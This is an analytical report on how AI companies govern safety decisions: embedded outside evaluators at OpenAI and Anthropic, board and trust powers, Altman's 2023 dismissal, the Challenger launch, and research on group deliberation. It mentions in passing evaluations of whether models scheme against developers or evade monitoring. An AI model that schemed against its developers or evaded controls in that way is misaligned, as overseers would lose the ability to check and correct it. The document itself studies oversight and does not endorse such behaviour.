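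In September, Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. The company announced narrower access on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

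| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
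| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for any non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over findings | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
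| May say how redactions affected the conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous, but Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, so the limits are hard for outsiders to judge. METR did its November assessment under a broader rule that let the company redact any non-public information, which is why the published version is missing so much of the key evidence.

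The rule about employees may matter most at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during use inside the company. Employees who have seen strange behaviour are an obvious source of evidence. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may lead a worried employee to say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects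 to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The terms he quotes also show that the four jobs are very different. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and "independent assessment" is indeed a loose description of it.

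An outside evaluator can avoid relying on an AI company for money more easily than for access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and a place to work. But OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see anything it asks for after the pilot begins, although Transluce will publish a list of what OpenAI refused. An evaluator that hopes for broader access next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. It is conjecture that this has softened any finding, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence against it.

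In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and Anthropic could take back any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. These ties are a reason to discount METR's agreement with a company, but not the faults it finds.

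Gyges is clearly right about authority. The evaluators only advise, and none of them can stop a training run or block a release. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners stationed inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them.

At OpenAI, evaluators can also bypass managers. Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee will therefore have evidence that the public lacks, without having to rely on the chief executive's account of it. OpenAI has also asked assessors to allow time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors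 should test*. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the decision is whether to release a model next week, the delay could mean that the public hears the warning too late to object.

These limits are more serious because, as Cotra points out, evaluators have no settled methods. A financial auditor can report that a company's accounts meet a known standard, and readers know roughly what that means. An evaluator who reports that the risk of losing control of a model is low is giving a personal judgement, and other experts need the evidence to see whether they agree. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself wherever they can. Anthropic argues that some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that trusted evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf. This is convincing for instructions that would help someone build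 a weapon, but less so for figures on how quickly the company's own research is speeding up, which governments and rival experts would need to judge whether to slow down.

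## What happens when company leaders decide, and can boards overrule them?

Outside evaluators can only advise, so the decision goes back to the executives who sign off under each company's safety policy. There is a serious argument for leaving it with them that doesn't depend on their being wiser than anyone else.

### The case for leaders

Leaders can see more of the evidence than anyone else. A researcher may know how an unreleased model behaves, a security engineer may know about an attempted break-in, and a lawyer may know what a regulator is planning, but the chief executive can hear from all three. As the earlier example of misleading reports showed, comparing several independent reports helps more than adding voters who have all read the same one.

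Leaders can also act quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training while it was still finding out how dangerous the model Astra was. A staff vote would have required briefing thousands of people first, and each briefing would have spread details of how the model attacks computers.

One person's decisions are also more likely to be consistent with each other. A leader who accepted every reason for stopping and still went ahead, as the majority did in the discursive dilemma, would have to explain the contradiction. A board can also dismiss a leader, and a court can question one, whereas nobody answers for the result of a secret ballot. But this last advantage exists only if somebody is able to hold the leader to account.

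### The case against leaders

Leaders have a lot of money at stake. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the closing price on 20 November, shortly after the company went public, each founder's shares were worth $21.3 billion. If a pause cut the price by 10%, each founder would lose $2.1 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If they do, each would personally bear about $430 million of that loss.

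Anthropic also has about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September, or roughly $35 billion every six months (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could cover its commitments during a six-month pause. But its longer-term commitments, nearly all for computing, come to about $900 billion, and it can meet those only if its revenue keeps growing very fast.

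Even a leader who owned no shares might accept too much risk, because outsiders would bear most of the damage. Suppose a missed danger does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, but only a quarter of that harm falls on the company. Someone who counts all the harm should stop if the chance of danger is above 1 in 201 (about 0.5%), while someone who counts only the company's share should stop if it is above 1 in 51 (about 2%). At a 1% chance, the leader would go ahead and the public would want to stop, even though they agree about the facts.

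Competition has the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's securities filing to mean that the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A leader who believes that a more careless company would otherwise win has a reason to set aside doubts about the next model.

These pressures would matter less if other people could check the leader's decisions. That is difficult because leaders control much of what their boards, staff and evaluators learn, which may be the most serious problem.

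### The Challenger launch

A well-documented example of this problem is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen the danger the day before. The forecast was for 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, a lot of soot had got past the first seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, and later compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, told NASA by telephone that Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F.

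The evidence was ambiguous. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the risk. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules and that a 53°F limit might delay the launch until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it, so at that point Thiokol had a veto.

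Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Around ten engineers were in the room. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, argued their case again until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Boisjoly's account, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, only the four senior executives voted. They recommended a launch. When NASA asked by phone whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

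Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the company couldn't do.

Suppose the evidence implied a 20% chance that the seals would fail, and that losing the shuttle would be 50 times as bad as a delay. The launch should then wait if the chance of failure is above about 2%. The managers cannot launch if they have to show that the risk is below 2%, but the engineers cannot stop the launch if they have to show that failure is, say, 95% certain. AI companies must also set a burden of proof whenever a test result is unclear, and who sets it may matter more than who votes.

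NASA had several levels of review above Mulloy, but they did not stop the launch. Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, treated the O-rings as an issue to settle at their own level. That night Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, two levels up, to discuss bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, and did not mention the argument with Thiokol. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that Reinartz had told him the concern was resolved. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. The top officials also didn't know that Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on the joint for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

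Challenger weakens the main argument for letting leaders decide, which is that they see the most evidence. The people at the top had less evidence than a mid-level engineer in Utah. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it ended in disaster. Nobody has counted how often managers overruled worried engineers and turned out to be right.

The Challenger case gives only limited support to staff votes. If the ten engineers had voted with the four managers, and all ten had stuck to their original advice, the launch would have lost ten to four. But nobody polled the engineers, and only Boisjoly and Thompson had kept objecting, so how the others would have voted is uncertain. Boisjoly himself told the commission that managers have the right to hear engineers and then decide. A smaller change might have been enough, such as requiring that the engineers' written advice reach the person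 making the final decision.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

A board is supposed to stop a leader from controlling both the decision and the evidence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

OpenAI's board then belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business. The board's duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and it had no duty to investors. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the company but had no board seat. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

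On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as board chair. In its announcement, the board said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications".

By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. In a letter described in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, OpenAI's staff then accused the directors of endangering the company's mission and demanded that they resign and bring both men back. The staff warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to everyone. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Mira Murati,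 whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Sutskever, who now said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

The staff had a lot to lose. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was due to close at the start of December. Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still going ahead on the assumption that it could get Altman back.

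Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.

The board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman throughout. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company, while the same people kept building the same technology outside its control. Although Microsoft had no vote, its offer made the board's power nearly useless within a weekend.

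### What later evidence added

At the time, OpenAI told its staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about safety or finances. It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI has not published the full report.

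Toner emphasized different points in a podcast interview two months later. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

More about Altman's dismissal came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, which OpenAI won. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever testified that he had considered his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal and had gathered evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati describing Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

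Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a clear explanation either, and called the directors' handling of it "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

The board may have had good reason to distrust Altman and still have handled his removal badly. Even if no particular model was in dispute, a chief executive's honesty is a safety matter, because the board depends on him for most of what it knows about safety. The directors then made a similar mistake by asking 770 people to accept a drastic decision without showing them any of the evidence for it.

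### Judgment, shared interest or pressure?

The letter was signed by 97% of the workforce and left out the views of only 23 people, so it looks much more like a vote than the petitions described earlier. It still lacked a secret ballot, a second option and any account of the board's evidence.

The result probably came partly from good judgment by staff, who knew how the company worked and could see that dismissing its leader without warning or a settled successor might wreck it. They were much less able to judge whether Altman had misled the board.

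The staff's shared interest makes their near-unanimity less informative. Suppose staff in this position would sign almost unanimously 95% of the time if the dismissal was a mistake, and 80% of the time if it was justified, because their jobs and shares were at risk either way. An outsider who had put the chance of a mistake at 50% should then raise it to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Having ten times as many employees would not change this, since the same interest would affect all of them.

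Many signers also didn't mean the threat literally. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises Business Insider interviews suggesting that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft. They thought it was slow and bureaucratic, and they might have lost money by moving there. Still, the board could not safely assume they were bluffing.

Pressure to sign is harder to measure, and any estimate of how many people signed because of it is conjecture. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, anyone who hadn't would stand out, and might soon be working for Altman again.

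Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, despite serious doubts about his honesty. Sutskever later explained that he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed. Since people could sign without trusting Altman, the letter is good evidence that staff wanted the company to survive, but poor evidence that the board was wrong about him. It also doesn't show how well staff would have judged a dangerous model, because nobody asked them to judge one. But it does show that employees with real power may use it to protect a leader from the people who are supposed to check him.

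### OpenAI's board today

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court. The attorneys general had made OpenAI's leaders change course, which its own board had failed to do.

The structure that the attorneys general accepted took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only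 the mission, not profits. Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, points out that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, which could include halting a release.

On paper, this is the strongest veto at any of the leading companies. The committee can stop a model without dismissing the chief executive, so it could avoid another crisis like the one in 2023. Taking profits out of safety decisions also gives directors a legal defence if investors complain about a delay.

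But the people who hold these powers are not very separate from the people they supervise. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. When the structure began, seven of the eight, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he should hear what management tells the company's directors.

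The Foundation also has a financial interest in the outcome. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have given to charity. Its directors might reasonably hesitate to halt a release, even though they would not lose that money themselves.

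Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its proceedings were confidential. When the company slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, it did not say what role, if any, the committee had played. Transluce will send the committee an unredacted report, which gives it at least one source of information that management does not control.

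### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's check on its leaders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that have no financial value but carry the right to choose directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust's share of the board was to grow in stages. The trust can now elect and remove four of the seven directors.

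The November 2026 share listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a rival power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share, which they hold jointly and which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This lets them choose the other three directors even if public shareholders object. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares normally have no vote.

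Investors therefore can't vote out a board for pausing. Going public usually exposes leaders to pressure from shareholders who want quick profits, and this structure largely prevents that. But it also protects the founders when their judgment is bad. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who sign off on dangerous models, are both co-founders and belong to the group that controls the founders' share.

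The trust cannot forbid a release on its own, except where the company's safety policy requires its approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It has to act through its directors instead. If it thought the chief executive was taking too much risk, it could ask its four directors to outvote the other three and overrule or dismiss him, and it could replace any who refused.

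The trust has that majority only when all four of its seats are filled. One was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive could break a tie, so he would have won if the board had split evenly over one of his own decisions.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, which is a real advantage over OpenAI's arrangement. At the time of the filing there were four of them and one vacancy:

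- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

They are accomplished people, but none of them made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On the theory set out earlier, their distance from the company could be useful because they are less likely to share its staff's mistakes. But they get most of their evidence from the company, through its Risk Reports and the staff's comments, which they usually receive after the decision.

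Other people can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders do so if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders will hold a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters. On his reading, they can veto attempts to dismantle the trust, which would be the most formal power that staff hold at any of these companies. The events of 2023 suggest how they might use it in a crisis. If the trust had just dismissed a popular chief executive, the founders and most of the staff could unite against it.

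The two systems compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the company | The Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through the directors it elects |
| Who chooses the supervisors | The Foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees |
| Company directors they choose | All | Four of seven |
| What they can block | A release, or any use without safeguards that the committee requires | Approvals that rest mainly on "marginal risk"; otherwise only what their directors can outvote |
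| Financial interest in the company | About $130 billion, held by the Foundation | None |
| Publicly known use of the power | Appointing directors; no known halt | Appointing directors; no known removal or block |

Neither company's supervisors have publicly overruled its leaders on a safety question. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because the leaders have decided well, because they adjust their plans to avoid a clash, or because the supervisors are weak. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The directors of both companies will have to use their own judgment then, because the law gives a public benefit corporation wide freedom to decide what benefits the public.

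### When leaders change their own rules

Safety commitments are meant to bind company leaders when keeping them becomes difficult. But the same leaders usually wrote the commitments, and several have changed them.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling superhuman AI. Both men left in May 2024 and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That may be a sensible way to organise it, but it made the promise much harder to check.

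OpenAI also changed the mission stated in its tax filings, which used to be building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from the need to make money for investors. Ebrahim noticed that the latest version leaves out the word "safely" and the part about money. Directors who may consider only the mission when they decide about safety have to rely on its wording. But the change doesn't itself affect how anyone tests a model, and the attorneys general separately required safety rules.

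When Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. Staff who wanted the promise restored had no formal way to object.

The most important change for the question of a pause came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Chris Painter of METR warned that replacing fixed limits with case-by-case judgment could let risk rise gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so both bodies had a chance to object, but neither did so publicly.

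Kaplan's argument has some force, as the earlier example of two competing companies showed. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment, and the founders now have far more to lose by keeping it. Outsiders can't tell whether the change of mind was honest or self-interested, because either would produce the same new policy and the same explanation.

Leaders do not always give way. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted a long and costly dispute with their own government. But that refusal concerned how customers may use the company's models, and the company lost some sales over it. If it had kept its promise to pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers.

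A chief executive can replace a published policy in an afternoon. OpenAI's leaders would find it harder to drop the rule that safety decisions may consider only the mission, because they would also have to deal with two states. The attorneys general of those states required OpenAI to write the mission into its legal charter, as Not For Private Gain explains, and to apply the rule to everything the Safety and Security Committee decides.

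## Does discussion before a decision improve it?

Discussion can save a group from a mistake it would have made by voting, but it can also make a decision worse. Thiokol's managers and engineers talked for half an hour before Challenger's launch, and the company's advice was worse after that meeting than before it. Discussion pools facts that people hold separately, but it also passes one person's errors on to everyone else.

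Suppose three reviewers have read the same report, and its evidence suggests that a system is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Each has also noticed a different warning sign that doubles the odds of danger. Each reviewer alone puts those odds at 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, so all three vote "safe". If they pool what they have seen, the odds become 1/4 × 2³ = 2, and all three should vote "dangerous". A lower quota would not have helped, because each reviewer votes "safe" with or without a warning sign. But if one of the signs was a misread log file, discussion spreads that error to all three reviewers.

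Groups are often bad at pooling what their members know. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus divided facts about candidates for a student post among the members of each group. The groups often missed the best candidate, although together they had all the facts they needed. In later experiments, people spent most of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

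### When people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested a very mild form of influence. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on two others and nothing on the remaining two.

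When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, which made the range a worse guide for anyone seeking advice. The students nevertheless became more confident.

The kind of average also mattered, because a few people guessed far too high. The mean of the first estimates for murders was 838, more than four times the true figure of 198, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, was 174. Anthropic's staff gave similarly lopsided answers about their productivity, so a company that collects such estimates should not rely on the ordinary mean.

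Closer agreement does not by itself make a group's average estimate less accurate. If error means the squared distance from the truth, the error of that average equals the members' average error minus the diversity (the variance) of their estimates. Suppose three employees estimate that a task will take 80, 100 and 150 hours, and it takes 100. Their mean is 110, so the group's error is 10² = 100. The members' average error is 967 and the diversity is 867, a difference of 100. If discussion brings everyone to 110, diversity falls to zero and each person's error becomes 100. The group's error is unchanged, but its members are more accurate on average. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual accuracy had improved.

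### Who influences whom

Becker's thesis also describes an experiment, published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017, on how the pattern of influence affects accuracy. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. They placed 1,040 of them in networks of 40. In half the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. People in the networks made an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates, and revised twice. The other 320 revised without seeing anyone else's estimates.

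| Pattern of influence | Change in the error of the group's mean | Change in the error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −10% | −12% |
| One central person, whose estimate pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| One central person, whose estimate pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| No contact | No significant change | No significant change |

The equal networks improved because people whose estimates were further from the truth revised them more, which moved the group towards the estimates of its more accurate members. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

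In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to try to reconcile the two results. When a few guesses are wildly high, they distort an equally weighted average, and giving one random person extra influence can help because that person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. When the estimates are spread more evenly, equal influence works better, so no pattern of influence was best for every question.

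*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) compares an ordinary meeting to the centralised networks, because talkative or persuasive people sway the rest. It suggests that such a discussion will probably help if more than half of the group starts on the same side of the mean as the truth. Suppose five people estimate 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10, with a mean of 4. If the truth is 3, four of the five are on the right side, so a randomly chosen dominant speaker has an 80% chance of pulling the group the right way. If the truth is 6, the chance is 20%. A company can't do this calculation in advance because it doesn't know the truth. Its dominant speaker is also unlikely to be random, and at Thiokol was the most senior manager in the room.

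### Many small discussions

A company can limit the damage from any one speaker by holding several separate discussions. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 5,180 people at a public event. The audience had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

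Navajas and colleagues analysed the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of the 1,400 members' first estimates. Answering a second time explains little of this improvement, because averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3% on questions people had not discussed.

Discussion made answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so errors that arose in one group's discussion could offset those from another's. Taking revised answers from people in different groups, instead of from whole groups, cut the error by a further 26% on average.

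The groups also did more than average their members' estimates. Their agreed answers were more accurate than the results of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, including rules that gave more weight to the most confident members or those who resisted influence. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest as a description of what they had done.

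These results are encouraging for a staff decision, but people can check a guess about the height of the Eiffel Tower against things they know, such as the height of one floor of a building. They have fewer such checks on whether AI agents will evade monitoring. The audience also had no shares that depended on the answer. And if every group starts from the same misleading report, holding separate discussions will not make their errors independent.

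### Why a show of hands is risky

Exchanging opinions does more harm when the question has only two answers. In Becker, Guilbeault and Smith's *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), groups of 20 answered yes-or-no questions, saw how the others had voted and then voted again. Someone in the majority has little reason to switch, so the first majority usually grows whether it is right or wrong. The share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points on average in the 33 trials where most people were right at first, and fell by 6.3 in the 26 where most were wrong. In one group, the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%.

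Sharing numbers does not fully solve the problem. In data from the 2017 network experiment, one group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. If they had voted on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, 74% would have wrongly answered "yes" at first, and 84% after seeing each other's estimates. Yet their mean estimate rose from 435 to 466, a little closer to the truth. An executive who saw only the votes would conclude that the group had become more certain the meal was under 600 calories, when its mean estimate had moved towards 600.

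Becker, Guilbeault and Smith recommend against voting when accuracy is the only aim. If an organisation must vote, they advise keeping the votes independent, or at least having people discuss facts without saying which answer they favour.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure of a meeting. It usually works as follows:

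1. A facilitator chooses a panel and asks a precise question, preferably one with a numerical answer.
2. Each member privately sends in an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median, the spread and the reasons, without names.
4. Members revise their estimates. Those who remain far from the middle explain why.
5. The panel repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop moving much. The final median is the group's answer, and the remaining spread shows how much the members still disagree.

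In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which answer was closest, and the Zurich experiment shows that a group can converge without becoming more accurate.

Anonymity keeps readers from discounting a junior engineer's reasons because of who wrote them. But the facilitator decides how to summarise those reasons, and a written summary may leave out details that a conversation would bring out. Evidence on whether conversation or written feedback works better is mixed. Becker cites a 1973 experiment in which talking improved estimates and written feedback did not, but several later experiments found that written feedback helped.

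### Citizens deliberate about AI

The questions in estimation experiments have correct answers, but much of the public debate about AI is about values. Organisers therefore use deliberation, in which ordinary people receive balanced information and discuss it in a structured way before giving a judgment. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, talks in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Organisers compare the two sets of answers to see whether opinions changed.

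Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum about AI chatbots in October 2023, with roughly 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. On average, participants became more positive about AI's effects. Meta treated the results as non-binding advice.

Anthropic went further that year in its Collective Constitutional AI project. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public control of technology, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the most widely supported rules. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about as capable. Participants never discussed the rules, so the project cannot show whether discussion would have changed their minds.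 Anthropic itself decided what to adopt for its commercial models, and later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to their rules.

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", described in *Science* in 2024, uses a language model as a mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The model drafts several statements meant to win wide support, predicts how each member would rank them and presents the likely favourite. Members criticise that statement, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Nobody had to act on the statements. The experiment measured agreement. Agreement can help a group find an acceptable compromise about risk, but it isn't evidence that the group has judged the risk correctly.

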